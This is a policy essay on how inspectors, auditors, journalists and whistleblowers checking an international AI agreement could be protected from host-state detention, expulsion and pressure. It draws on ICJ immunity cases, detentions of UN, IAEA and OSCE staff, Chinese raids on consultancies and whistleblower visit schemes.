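In 1985, a UN human rights body asked Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian, to write a report on human rights and youth. He never appeared to present it. Romania said this was because he had heart disease, but Mazilu wrote to the UN that the authorities were refusing him a travel permit and had put strong pressure on his whole family after he declined to give up the report. Romania argued that an expert's immunity begins only when the expert travels for the mission, and that in the expert's home country it covers only acts done for the mission.

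In *Applicability of Article VI, Section 22, of the Convention on the Privileges* (1989), the International Court of Justice held unanimously that experts have immunity whether or not they travel, including against their own state, unless that state made a valid reservation to Section 22 when it joined the convention. Judge Jens Evensen added that the protection must also cover the expert's family to a reasonable extent. The Romanian government fell within days of the opinion, so it is not known whether it would have complied.

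In the later case, two companies sued Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer and the UN's investigator on the independence of judges, for defamation after he criticised Malaysian justice in a magazine interview. They demanded about $12 million each, and more lawsuits followed. The UN Secretary-General certified that Cumaraswamy had spoken as part of his UN mission. Malaysia's foreign minister did not mention this to the trial court, and the country's highest court dismissed Cumaraswamy as "an unpaid, part-time provider of information".

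In *Difference Relating to Immunity from Legal Process of a Special Rapporteur* (1999), the International Court of Justice upheld the immunity of Cumaraswamy, a UN special rapporteur, by fourteen votes to one. It held that the Secretary-General's finding of immunity creates a presumption that national courts can set aside only for the most compelling reasons. The government must pass the finding to its courts, and the courts must decide on immunity before anything else. Otherwise an expert could go through years of expensive litigation before winning on immunity, which is roughly what Cumaraswamy faced.

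The two opinions suggest that an AI treaty should ban reservations about a state's own nationals and let the head of the inspectorate certify which acts were official. Both provisions would help an inspector in a country whose courts are willing to rule against the government, but neither would by itself free an inspector who had been jailed.

### Cases in which protection failed

On 28 October 2019, Iranian guards stopped an IAEA inspector at the entrance to the Natanz enrichment plant, saying that she had tested positive for traces of explosives. Iran told other governments that the traces disappeared after she "sneaked out" to the toilet, and that investigators then took apart the plumbing, according to Middle East Eye's *Iran says atomic inspector 'sneaked out to WC' to hide explosive traces*. Officials took her travel documents and questioned her. She left the country on 30 October without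 facing trial. Bloomberg's *Iran Nuclear Crisis Escalates With New Inspections Report* says that the IAEA rejected Iran's account and objected to the delay in her departure. Iran asked the agency to take her off its list of inspectors.

On 26 March 2019, about a dozen armed men detained Moncef Kartas at Tunis airport. Kartas, a citizen of both Tunisia and Germany, investigated breaches of the arms embargo on Libya for the UN Security Council. The men searched his flat and took UN documents and a device for tracking civilian flights, according to his side's account in the UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention's *Opinion No. 26/2020 concerning Moncef Kartas (Tunisia)* (2020). After 16 days he learned of the charges, which included passing defence secrets to a foreign state and using radio frequencies without a permit. Espionage can carry the death penalty in Tunisia, though DW noted that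 the country had not enforced it for years.

The UN began demanding the release of its arms expert, Kartas, on the second day of his detention. According to Business Recorder, Tunisia replied that he had entered on a Tunisian passport and had no immunity, and that the allegations did not concern his UN work. Germany sided with the UN but had no right to send its consul, because Kartas was a national of both countries and one state of nationality cannot claim consular access against another. Tunisia allowed a visit in May as a gesture of goodwill, according to German Practice in International Law's *Germany weighs in on immunity of German-Tunisian UN arms expert*.

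A court released Kartas on 21 May after eight weeks in detention, on the day the Security Council was due to discuss the case. Kartas flew to Berlin the next day. The charges remained, and Kartas's fixer, a local helper, faced similar ones, according to Al-Monitor's *Tunisia frees UN expert but 'battle has only just begun'* (2019). According to the 2020 opinion, Kartas's side said that the investigation was still open and that Tunisia still had the papers. The opinion also records that the arrest stopped the rest of the UN panel from travelling to Tunisia for months.

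**Eastern Ukraine, since 2022.** The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) ran a monitoring mission in Ukraine until Russia's full-scale invasion. Russia, one of the OSCE's 57 members, had authorised the mission, as PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, pointed out. In 2022 Russian and Russian-backed forces detained three of the mission's Ukrainian staff, Maksym Petrov, Dmytro Shabanov and Vadym Golda. That September a court in occupied territory sentenced Petrov and Shabanov to 13 years each. The OSCE (2022) condemned the decision as the result of "so-called 'legal proceedings'". Golda received 14 years in July 2024. The charges included treason and espionage, according to ULAG's *On July 8, 2026, the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly adopted a Declaration* (2026).

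All three men are still in prison. In early November 2026, Ukraine's foreign ministry said Russia had moved Golda to a prison medical facility in its Tambov region, according to 24 Канал's *Россия незаконно заключила в тюрьму сотрудника ОБСЕ* (2026). Days later, Germany, France and the UK again demanded the men's release, according to The Insider's *Germany, France and the UK demand Russia release three Ukrainian former OSCE* (2026).

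Since 2021, the Houthi movement, which controls Yemen's capital, Sanaa, has detained UN staff in several waves and accused many of them of spying. One employee of the World Food Programme died in custody in February 2025. By December 2025 the UN counted 69 staff in detention, all Yemeni, and the Houthis had referred some of them to a special criminal court. In October 2025 Houthi forces confined 15 foreign staff to a UN compound, but within days they let 12 of them fly out.

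### Why foreigners go home and local staff go to prison

In most of these cases, foreigners fared better than local staff. Somalia and Ethiopia ordered foreign officials out and Iran let a foreign inspector leave after two days, while the people detained for long periods were Ukrainians and Yemenis. The headline of ZMINA's *Had they detained foreign nationals, there would have been a greater outcry* (2026) gives one explanation. A foreigner's government can penalize the state for an arrest. A state also cannot easily expel its own citizens, and it can charge them with treason, which normally applies only to people who owe the state loyalty.

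Kartas fits the pattern only partly. Tunisia used Kartas's Tunisian citizenship to deny the expert's immunity, while German citizenship gave Kartas the German government's support and a country to go to. Mazilu and Cumaraswamy were nationals of the states that acted against them, but neither was sentenced to prison. Romania kept Mazilu from travelling, and Malaysia left Cumaraswamy to fight lawsuits. The three OSCE monitors had a government demanding their release, but it was at war with the state that held them. Citizenship therefore seems to matter less than whether some government has the will and leverage to get a person out. Foreigners without treaty status, such as consultants and reporters, have spent far longer in custody than the inspector at Natanz.

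The sample is small and leaves out unreported departures, but it is enough to justify treating local hiring as one of the most dangerous decisions in designing an inspectorate.

### What this means for an AI inspectorate

An inspectorate at the 20,000-chip data centre would want local people for jobs such as interpreting, driving, and opening server racks. The safest rule is to hire them only for work that reveals nothing the host state could call a secret. Interpreters hear everything, so they cannot meet this rule. Bringing them from abroad would cost more but would remove the easiest targets for arrest.

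Whole-lab inspection makes this harder, since inspectors would have to read engineers' internal messages in Chinese or English. Many of the Americans who could do this best in Beijing were born in China or have family there. The host state might treat them as Tunisia treated Kartas, or pressure their relatives, as Mazilu said Romania did. The treaty could provide that an inspector's status depends only on accreditation, whatever passport the inspector used at the border. It could also protect relatives in the host state, though this protection would be hard to enforce.

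Inspectors' records need similar care. Kartas lost UN files because they were in the flat that police searched. An AI inspectorate could send its findings home encrypted every day, so that arresting an inspector would gain the host state little. But the host state will object to inspectors exporting code or training logs, and Iran's reaction to a few pages from Fordow shows that even a small lapse can become a grievance. It might work to send out conclusions and measurements, and leave copies of the most sensitive material in an on-site store that neither side can open alone. The inspectorate would have to accept that it could lose the store.

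Reciprocal inspection probably protects foreign inspectors better than immunity does. If China arrested an American inspector in a Shanghai laboratory, Chinese inspectors in California could be arrested in return, and both governments would know this in advance. None of the detentions above tests this, because the IAEA, the UN and the OSCE had no inspectors from the host state whom they could arrest or expel in return. Reciprocity doesn't protect local employees, and if one side expels the other's inspectors, the other will probably do the same, so both will lose access at the same time.

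When the host state rejects an inspector, the replacement must be able to do the same work. An AI treaty could copy the OPCW's rule that bars a state from rejecting team members once an inspection is announced. It could go further and cap how many objections a state may make each year, or keep a rejected inspector in post until an equally qualified successor arrives. All of these rules depend on a reserve of approved specialists.

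That reserve would be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Salaries for 100 inspectors, about as many as the OPCW has, would total $8–13 million a year at IAEA and OPCW rates and $50–300 million at industry rates. Governments that build large data centres could afford the higher figure. Civil-service pay rules and the awkwardness of paying an inspector several times as much as the head of the organisation are more likely obstacles.

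Paying less would mean recruiting people who expect to move on to the companies they inspect, or borrowing engineers from those companies' competitors. Either would give a host state a defensible reason to reject inspectors. The OPCW also limits its inspectors to seven years' service, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues say already causes it to lose experience. They expect AI inspection procedures to need continuous revision because the technology changes every 6 to 24 months. Specialists in reserve would therefore have to keep practising. The inspectorate could employ them on routine visits in friendly countries, which would keep their skills current and let a replacement start work as soon as a host state rejected an inspector.

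## Consultants, auditors and journalists without treaty protection

Most people who tell outsiders about another country's AI industry do not work under a treaty, so they cannot claim immunity as treaty inspectors can. Analysts search public tenders to see who is buying chips, consultants question suppliers on behalf of investors, auditors check factories for foreign customers, and reporters interview engineers. The host state can therefore treat ordinary parts of their jobs, such as asking questions and sending the answers abroad, as offences.

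An AI agreement could come to depend on investigators without treaty protection. Governments that cannot agree on official inspectors might let private firms audit data centres or evaluate models instead. If a host state expels the official inspectors, reporters and analysts may be the only outsiders still investigating there.

### The 2023 raids on consultancies

Mintz Group, an American firm, checks the backgrounds of employees and business partners for corporate clients. In March 2023 Chinese authorities closed its Beijing office and detained five local employees, all Chinese (CNN, 2023). The foreign ministry said at the time that China suspected the firm of illegal business operations.

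In July, Beijing's statistics bureau ruled that Mintz had conducted 37 "foreign-related statistical investigations" without approval between March 2019 and July 2022. The bureau confiscated 5.34 million yuan that Mintz had earned from this work and fined it the same amount, for a total of about $1.5 million, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Newsday's *China fines US research firm $1.5 million in crackdown on information-gathering* reports that the bureau gave no details of the violation. In March 2025, two years after the raid, Mintz said that China had released all five employees. By then the firm had closed its operations in Beijing and Hong Kong, according to Michigan Public (2025).

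The offence matters more than the fine to anyone designing an AI scheme, because a private auditor who counts chips for a foreign verifier could easily commit it too. Chinese rules from 2004 require official permission for market and social surveys that a foreign organisation commissions, pays for or receives the results of. Mintz's 37 projects stretched over more than three years, so a host state's tolerance of an activity is poor evidence that the activity is legal.

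In April 2023 police questioned staff at the Shanghai office of Bain & Company, an American management consultancy. In May state security officers raided Capvision, a Shanghai-based expert network that pays specialists to take calls from investors and other clients. Chinese state television showed the raid and said that foreign clients, some with close ties to governments and intelligence agencies, had used such calls to get secrets about defence and advanced technology. It also reported that a researcher at a state-owned company had received six years in prison for passing secrets to clients abroad in paid consultations.

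Foreign consultants have gone to prison too. In January 2024 China's foreign ministry confirmed that a court had sentenced Ian Stones, a British consultant who had worked in the country for decades, to five years for illegally supplying intelligence to foreign parties.

Chinese state media defended the Mintz penalty on two grounds. Global Times' *China’s penalties on Mintz Group in accordance with laws, regulations* calls obeying local law a very basic requirement for foreign companies, and also says that China needs countermeasures against an American campaign of economic containment. Under the first argument, a foreign firm can stay safe by finding out what the law requires and doing it, but compliance can't protect a consultancy from countermeasures in a dispute between two governments.

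### Espionage, data and supply-chain laws

All three raids came before China's revised Counter-Espionage Law took effect on 1 July 2023. The old law covered state secrets and intelligence. The revision added any other documents, data, materials or items that concern national security or national interests, and it defines neither term. An engineer who tells an auditor how many chips arrived last month would struggle to know in advance whether that number concerns national security. The revision also lets investigators examine people's electronic devices and stop suspects from leaving the country.

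An investigator who obtains data in China may still be unable to send it abroad. Two Chinese laws from 2021, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, forbid anyone to give data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement body without the government's approval. Similar secrecy rules long kept American regulators from inspecting the audit papers of Chinese companies listed in New York. It is unclear whether an international AI verifier would count as a law-enforcement body, so negotiators would have to settle that in the agreement.

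A company can break the law even by investigating its own branch in China. Treharne (2026), in *Why global investigation playbooks create local legal exposure in China*, warns that rules on data ownership, data transfers and employment are different there, so a company that investigates the way it does elsewhere may become legally liable because of the investigation itself.

The newest rules are directly relevant to counting chips. In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, published supply-chain security regulations known as Order 834. Under Article 13, the authorities can act against anyone who breaks Chinese law while investigating supply chains or collecting information about them in China.

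Law firms disagree about how much Article 13 changes. Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security* describes it as a ban on unauthorised audits. Steptoe's *Two Regulations, One Direction* says it creates no new prohibition and leaves legitimate due diligence lawful. The wording favours Steptoe, since the article applies only to inquiries that already violate some other rule. But those other rules include the survey rules used against Mintz and the undefined parts of the espionage law. CMS's *China Releases Key Regulations to Safeguard Industrial and Supply Chain Security* notes that foreign companies routinely send their Chinese suppliers audit requests and questionnaires about raw materials and labour conditions, and that the scope of Article 13 remains undefined.

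The Ministry of Justice explained, in Zhong Lun's translation, that China had no dedicated law on supply-chain security and that Article 13 responds to illegal information-gathering. In June the Commerce Ministry added procedures for investigating foreigners who harm Chinese supply chains, for example by dropping a Chinese supplier to comply with American sanctions. Akin's *China's Mechanism for Industrial and Supply Chain Resilience and Security* (2026) describes both sets of rules as a reaction to foreign sanctions and trade restrictions. The penalties include trade bans and limits on foreigners' right to work or live in China. Companies under investigation may submit a defence and can sometimes obtain an exemption.

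On 5 August 2026 the ministry prohibited everyone in China from dealing with six American organisations, including auditors, that it accused of supporting sanctions over alleged forced labour in the Xinjiang region, according to Xinhua's *China announces countermeasures against six U.S. entities* (2026). They included Verité and the Responsible Business Alliance, which work on labour conditions in factories, and Altana, which uses AI to map supply chains. China also suspended follow-up factory inspections involving American certification bodies, according to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026).

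ChinaTechNews' *Beijing launches its broadest trade retaliation since Busan truce* (2026) cites the consultancy Eurasia Group, which said China had never before sanctioned firms that help enforce the American forced-labour law. Zhong Lun mentions a US data firm that China punished on similar grounds in 2023, so the practice may be a little older. Eurasia Group also noted that China had kept the measures reversible ahead of talks with Washington, so the two governments can end up bargaining over an auditor's right to work.

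This affects the most basic job in AI verification, because tracing chips to establish a baseline closely resembles Altana's work. The Chinese case against such firms also rests partly on who pays them. Global Times' *A GT investigation examines the funding, government ties and questionable business practices* (2026) reviews their government contracts and funding records and portrays the firms as part of "Washington's machinery of restrictions against China". A private AI evaluator with a Pentagon contract would invite the same charge.

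### Closing the databases

Outsiders can learn a lot about a country's AI without going there, if its public records stay open. Chinese agencies publish tenders, and companies file ownership details with a public registry. In 2022, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used purchasing records to show that suppliers to the Chinese military were ordering AI chips designed by American companies.

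Much of this material became harder to reach in 2023. In April, CNKI, the main Chinese database of academic papers, suspended foreign universities' access to some of its collections. Wind, a financial data company, limited foreign clients' access to company registration data, and some company-search services stopped working from abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2023 that American think-tank studies based on open Chinese records, including Georgetown's, had helped prompt the restrictions.

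If that report is right, the researchers lost access partly because they documented their sources so carefully. A verifier that relies on open records faces the same tradeoff, since publishing its sources makes its findings more convincing but could lead the state to restrict them. It can save copies while the records are open. These won't show later purchases, but they preserve part of the baseline.

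### Expelling reporters

Governments usually remove foreign reporters through visa decisions, which involve no trial. The Foreign Correspondents' Club of China counted nine expulsions and visa refusals between 2013 and early 2020, as reported by CPJ (2020), a press-freedom organisation. Governments can also limit reporters' stays by issuing short visas. In 2019, at least 12 correspondents in China received credentials for six months or less instead of the usual year, more than double the previous year's number, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2020).

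China's mass expulsions of journalists in 2020 followed American restrictions on Chinese media. In February the US State Department designated Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, as a foreign mission, a status it eventually gave to 15 Chinese outlets. China then expelled three Wall Street Journal correspondents over the headline of an opinion article. In March, Washington ordered Xinhua to cut the number of Chinese nationals on its American staff by 40%, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Xinhua reporter’s visa revoked in retaliation for NY Times reporter’s expulsion* (2026). Later that month China gave The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post ten days to hand in the credentials of American reporters whose permits would soon expire, according to ChinaFile's *When China Reporters Can’t Report from China* (2020). China expelled at least 18 journalists from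 the three papers in the first half of the year, according to AP's *US and China trade journalist expulsions days after Trump visits Xi* (2026).

The two governments later let a few correspondents back in, but the dispute resumed in 2026. In February China expelled Vivian Wang of The New York Times, the first expulsion of an American outlet's reporter since 2020, according to Roush (2026) in *China expelled NYTimes journalist after Taiwan president spoke at DealBook summit*. The newspaper had broadcast an interview with Taiwan's president at a conference in which Wang had no role. China's foreign ministry accused the paper of a severe breach of the one-China principle. It also accused Wang of obtaining interviews by deception, according to Ji (2026) in *China defends decision to revoke New York Times reporter's residence permit*. In May the United States revoked a Xinhua reporter's visa in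 return. The Times now has one correspondent in China, down from about a dozen, and The Washington Post has none, according to the American Foreign Policy Council (2026).

In July the US government announced it would limit foreign journalists' stays to 240 days, or 90 for Chinese journalists, with extensions possible. It said it needed to vet visa holders better, according to AP's *China warns of reciprocal countermeasures after U.S. shortens foreign journalist visas* (2026). China replied that the rule broke an understanding the two countries had reached in 2021, and reserved the right to retaliate, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to protect lawful rights, interests of Chinese journalists* (2026).

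These exchanges suggest that reciprocity, which looked like the best protection for treaty inspectors, may not be enough to protect them. China and the United States could each respond to an expulsion by expelling the other's reporters, but the expulsions happened anyway, and both sides ended up with fewer reporters. This is probably because China's government does not value the presence of American reporters and can manage with fewer of its own in the United States. Reciprocal inspection would be safer the more each government needs to know what is happening in the other's laboratories.

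In March 2023 Russia's security service arrested Evan Gershkovich, a Wall Street Journal reporter with Russian press accreditation, in Yekaterinburg. It accused him of collecting secrets about a tank manufacturer for the CIA, which he, the newspaper and the US government denied. After a closed trial, a court sentenced him to 16 years in July 2024. Two weeks later Russia freed him in a prisoner exchange that also returned to Russia a convicted assassin held in Germany. Accreditation did not protect Gershkovich from 16 months in custody. He got out because Western governments held someone Russia wanted, and few private AI auditors could count on a similar exchange.

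Local journalists face the greatest risk of prison. *Beijing restricts journalists, yes, but foreign media keeps self-sabotaging too*, published in June 2026 by the China newsletter toosimple, put the number of journalists in Chinese jails at 113, more than in any other country. The Committee to Protect Journalists counted 50 at the end of 2024. Press-freedom groups differ over whom to count as a journalist and which imprisonments to attribute to journalism, so their totals are more useful for comparing countries within one list than for comparing one list with another.

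### Reporting from outside

In 2018 China declined to renew the visa of Megha Rajagopalan, the Beijing bureau chief of BuzzFeed News, who had reported on the treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. Rajagopalan continued the work from abroad with Alison Killing, an architect, and Christo Buschek, a programmer.

Killing noticed that the online satellite map run by Baidu, a Chinese internet company, showed blank tiles over known detention camps. The team checked other known camps and found the same thing. Buschek then wrote software to find every blank tile in Xinjiang. It found about five million, because the map also censored military bases, power stations and some factories. Camps need roads, staff and supplies, so the team kept only the tiles near towns and major roads, which left about 50,000 locations. They then searched uncensored satellite images of those places from other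 providers for high walls, watchtowers and barbed wire.

In August 2020 they reported that China had built more than 260 fortified compounds since 2017. From the images, the team could date construction, measure buildings and see which compounds were growing, but not who was inside, why they were held, or how guards treated them. To learn about these things, the team interviewed 28 former detainees, many of whom had reached Kazakhstan. The team could only infer the number of prisoners from floor space. The method also depended on a mistake that Baidu could correct after reading the article.

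AI would be harder to study this way. A camp needs watchtowers, which satellites can see, but a data centre training a forbidden model looks the same as one serving a shopping app, so satellites can only narrow the search. The Xinjiang team also had witnesses who had left the country. An AI verifier would need former data-centre staff who were abroad and willing to talk, and there would probably be few of them.

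The knowledge lost because of the expulsions is hard to measure. Surveys measure how reporters are treated, not what readers no longer learn. A useful study would compare stories from before and after March 2020 and count how many included named sources inside China or scenes the reporter had witnessed. It would also have to separate the effects of the expulsions from those of China's pandemic restrictions, which began with the Wuhan lockdown in January 2020 and also limited where reporters could go. The Xinjiang investigation, which won a Pulitzer Prize, shows that excellent reporting from outside China is possible, but three specialists needed many months to answer a question about large buildings.

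### American visa bans on researchers and regulators

Democracies also use visa bans against unwelcome investigators. In December 2025 the US State Department barred five Europeans from the country. DW identified them as Thierry Breton, the European Union's former commissioner for technology rules; Imran Ahmed, the British head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which studies harmful content on social media; Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of the German group HateAid; and Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index.

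The US government said the five Europeans had pressed American platforms to censor Americans. It banned them under a power in immigration law to exclude foreigners whose presence could have "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences", and said it might add more names, according to TechRepublic's *US Imposes Visa Bans on Five Europeans*. That power does not require an offence. *Trump Bars Global Censorship Agents From Entering US* (Mitchell, 2025) reported that a US official accepted that the five people's conduct might have been legal in their own countries. Breton called the ban a "witch hunt".

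Ahmed already lived in the United States and sued to prevent deportation. A court issued a temporary order protecting him, but in September 2026 Judge Loretta Preska dismissed the case. Preska wrote that Ahmed "very well may have valid causes of action" but that a recent appeal ruling meant the court had no jurisdiction to hear them. She left the temporary order in place, according to *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him* (Singh and Raymond, 2026).

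The American bans are much milder than the Chinese and Russian cases. The US government imprisoned none of the five, and Ahmed could challenge it in court. But a foreigner who evaluates American AI models would be vulnerable to the same kind of ban, because their work could influence European rules on American companies. A scheme that treats only authoritarian countries as difficult hosts would not cover this risk, and a Chinese negotiator would raise it.

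### What a legal authorisation would need

The simplest protection is for the verifier to appoint private evaluators as official experts on mission, which would give them functional immunity. Some host states will refuse, and some firms will not want the status. The alternative is an explicit authorisation in the host state's own law. The cases above suggest what it should contain:

- A description of the work in ordinary terms, such as counting chips, copying purchase records, questioning staff and testing models, with a statement that none of it is espionage, an unapproved survey or illegal supply-chain research.
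- A clause binding every agency that could bring a case. A city statistics bureau fined Mintz, and an AI ministry might never think to consult one.
- Advance approval to send listed kinds of records to the verifier, so that the auditor does not have to apply for each file.
- Protection for local employees, and for suppliers and engineers who answer the auditor's questions.
- Protection that continues after the agreement ends. Otherwise the host state could withdraw and then prosecute auditors for their earlier visits.
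- Visas that last for the whole assignment, which the state cannot cancel because of something the auditor's employer or government does elsewhere. For the same reason, the firm should be exempt from trade countermeasures.
- A named court with the power to hear a challenge before the state deports or tries anyone. Ahmed's case shows why this cannot be left to general law.

In the United States this would probably take an act of Congress, because an official's promise not to use the immigration power would not bind the next administration. In China it would need to come from a level high enough to bind both the Ministry of State Security and the technology ministries.

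A government could still repeal the authorisation or claim that an auditor had gone beyond it, for example by deceiving interviewees, as China accused Wang of doing. The authorisation should therefore require the state to give the verifier its evidence within a few days, and to leave the auditor at liberty in the meantime. The authorisation mainly protects against accidental violations and local officials acting on their own. It also makes a deliberate arrest easier to recognise as a breach of the agreement.

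### How self-censorship shows

A host state can influence what investigators report without removing any of them. FCCC's *Media Freedoms Report 2025* (2026) presents a survey of 89 correspondents by the Foreign Correspondents' Club of China. In it, 77% reported that people had turned down interviews for lack of permission to talk to foreign reporters, and four in ten said their Chinese colleagues had experienced harassment or intimidation. Almost half said new subjects, including emerging technologies, had become sensitive in the past year. Obstruction by police or other officials was reported by 64%, while the figure for police obstruction in FCCC's *Media Freedoms Report 2024* (2025) was 42%. The samples are small and the questions may differ, so it is less certain that obstruction rose than that it is high.

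Reporters and editors adjust to this. Hanna Sahlberg, then the club's president, warned that even foreign media might avoid stories that seem "too troublesome, or costly, to tell in China", according to the Sarawak Tribune. AP found that Wang's expulsion had made other Western outlets uneasy about interviewing Taiwan's president. Outlets don't need to announce that they have decided against an interview, so these decisions can go unrecorded.

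Auditors have sometimes been more open about withdrawing. In September 2020 five auditing organisations, including France's Bureau Veritas and Germany's TÜV SÜD, told The Wall Street Journal that they would stop checking labour conditions in Xinjiang. Customers could then tell that the region's factories no longer had independent checks. An auditor who stays and asks easier questions is worse for a verifier, because the reports look the same as before.

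Some signs that an auditor is withholding criticism would show up across a series of reports on AI data centres. The auditor might rely more on documents the operator supplied and less on interviews, stop visiting repair shops, or criticise sites in other countries for faults it never mentions in the inspected state. Each sign has innocent explanations, and a report without complaints may describe a well-run data centre. Comparing the same firm's work in several countries would help show whether it is withholding criticism.

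A verifier can make omissions easier to see by fixing the questions in advance and requiring the auditor to answer each one or mark it "refused" or "not asked". If the entry for chips sent away for repair changes from a number to "not asked", the verifier knows where to look next, without the auditor having to accuse anybody. Staff outside the host state would sign and publish the form, so that no local employee has to decide what to leave out. The verifier should also pay the auditor directly, because a firm that depends on the data centre's operator for its next contract has another reason to withhold criticism.

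## Protecting employees and witnesses who stay in the country

An auditor who lives abroad can sign a report that would be dangerous for a local employee to sign. But often only the people who work in a data centre know what its chips did last month, and the host state's police can arrest them. These employees may reveal a violation deliberately, as whistleblowers, or accidentally in an interview, for instance by mentioning a training run that does not appear in the company's records.

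*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on AI research and puts whistleblowers first among those for finding secret projects. Human sources matter so much because research can need very little hardware. Scher cites a finding that around half of the innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end AI chips to develop, and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

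### Routine visits to a building the verifier secures

Baker and colleagues describe a whistleblower scheme for a host state that would try to block or alter reports as well as punish the people who make them. Ordinary encryption is poor protection against such a state. Tor, for example, hides who is communicating with whom online, but it can't help an engineer who types in front of a camera or whose computer already has spyware on it. Employees would therefore report in person:

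1. The verifier sets up and guards an office near the AI company's own offices.
2. The host state sends the relevant employees there from time to time. Every visit lasts equally long, so an employee who reports a violation does not stay longer than one with nothing to say.
3. The verifier checks that it is meeting the right people. It can look at their publications and social media, ask questions that someone in the job should be able to answer, and judge whether the number of staff is plausible. An impostor could also report the deception.
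4. Each employee checks the host state's declarations. The company loads the relevant ones, such as training code and a record of which projects used how much compute, onto a single computer. A representative of each side supervises from where neither can see the screen or keyboard. The verifier may take away only a *cryptographic hash*, a short string calculated from the files that changes if anyone alters them. If it matches the hash of the declaration that the verifier received elsewhere, the employee has checked the same declaration.
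5. The employee tells the verifier about any discrepancy. Employees may describe a violation and say where to look for evidence, but may not hand over models, data or code. The two sides also agree which questions the verifier may ask, so the host state can find out from its employees if the verifier is fishing for trade secrets.

The fourth step lets employees expose a violation they did not know about. Suppose the declaration for the 20,000-chip data centre shows 5,000 chips answering customers' queries throughout April. An engineer who spent that month training a model on those chips may have thought the work was legal, but would see at once that the declaration was false.

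TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees, too many for everyone to make these visits, so the host state would mainly send those most likely to know something. Baker and colleagues suggest that Tor might be good enough for employees whom the state does not watch closely.

They would also give employees reasons to report, including training, a workplace culture that respects whistleblowers, money and asylum. The usual model for the payments is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, according to Scher. To discourage false allegations, Baker and colleagues would pay only for those that someone else can confirm. A state could still weaken these incentives by dividing the secret work so that each person knows little.

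Visits of equal length conceal who spoke, but what the verifier does next may still give that person away. If it demands to see a particular hall the following week, and only six people knew what was in it, the police can narrow their search to those six. The verifier would do better to find the same fact in customs data or satellite images before making such a demand, so that it can cite those instead.

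### When the host state stops the visits

The regular visits depend on the host state's consent. If the state stops sending employees, all five steps fail at once because the verifier no longer meets the staff. It can't show them declarations, and the whistleblowers among them can't avoid notice by being part of a larger group.

The online channels, the rewards and the offer of asylum remain, but they are less useful to the people who know most, because the state will watch them. When the verifier sees the warning signs that preceded Iran's restrictions, such as the rejection of specialist inspectors, it can prepare by asking for an extra round of visits and explaining to everyone how to make contact from abroad. It should also keep no names in the office, which the police may search after the inspectors leave.

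### Private interviews in Iraq, 2002–2003

Resolution 1441, which the Security Council adopted in November 2002, gave UN inspectors in Iraq an unusually strong right to interview people. They could question anyone in private, at a place of their choosing and without Iraqi officials present, and could help people leave Iraq with their families to be interviewed abroad.

In January 2003 Hans Blix, who led the UN's chemical, biological and missile inspectors, told the Security Council that the inspectors had asked about 11 people for interviews in Baghdad. All had insisted on having an official witness or on meeting at the government's monitoring office. Blix suggested that these people might want proof that they had said nothing the authorities would dislike. By 7 March the inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews, and ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms, seven of them in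 the previous week.

The US government pressed for interviews abroad, but Blix was reluctant at first and said the inspectors would neither abduct people nor act as a defection agency. A scientist who left with a spouse and children might still have parents and siblings in Iraq. By March Blix had concluded that it was hard to rule out pressure on witnesses inside the country, and he planned to request interviews abroad. The inspectors withdrew on 18 March, two days before the invasion, before any took place.

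Iraqi scientists had to choose whether to meet inspectors alone, and their government could see what each one chose. Under Baker and colleagues' scheme, employees don't face this choice, because everyone on the list goes and stays for the same length of time. An AI agreement should apply this rule to interviews as well as whistleblowing.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a prominent AI proposal, is weaker than Resolution 1441 in one respect. It would have the United States and China interview each other's researchers, but would let the researcher's home state oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. A researcher is unlikely to reveal a violation in front of an official from the government that ordered it, though it is reasonable to worry that an interviewer from a rival power might threaten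 or bribe a witness.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) instead recommends neutral settings and guarantees of safety. Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries as interviewers. The host state could also ask its employees afterwards what the interviewer had asked, which would expose most misconduct without requiring an official in the room.

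### How many people would know about a violation

Developers often name the people who worked on a model, which gives a rough idea of how many might be able to report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted the names for the first three models below, and Scher and colleagues counted them for the Chinese models.

| Model | Developer | People named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI (US) | 287, of whom 85 were core contributors |
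| Llama 3 | Meta (US) | 529, of whom 222 were core contributors |
| Gemini | Google DeepMind (US/UK) | 1,254, of whom 712 were core contributors |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek (China) | 199 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba (China) | 177 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI (China) | 168 |

Companies define contributors differently, and the GPT-4 figure leaves out the Microsoft staff who supported the computing infrastructure. The Chinese lists are still shorter, so a verifier may have fewer potential informants in China than in the United States. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies together have about 5,000 technical staff.

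How many people would know about a violation depends on what it is. Many people would know something about a secret data centre, including builders, chip and electricity suppliers, and the company's finance, procurement and legal staff. A false declaration about a known site might involve only some researchers, the officials who ordered it and the specialists who fooled the monitoring equipment. Tampering with hardware takes rarer skills. One academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, few enough for a verifier to meet most of them.

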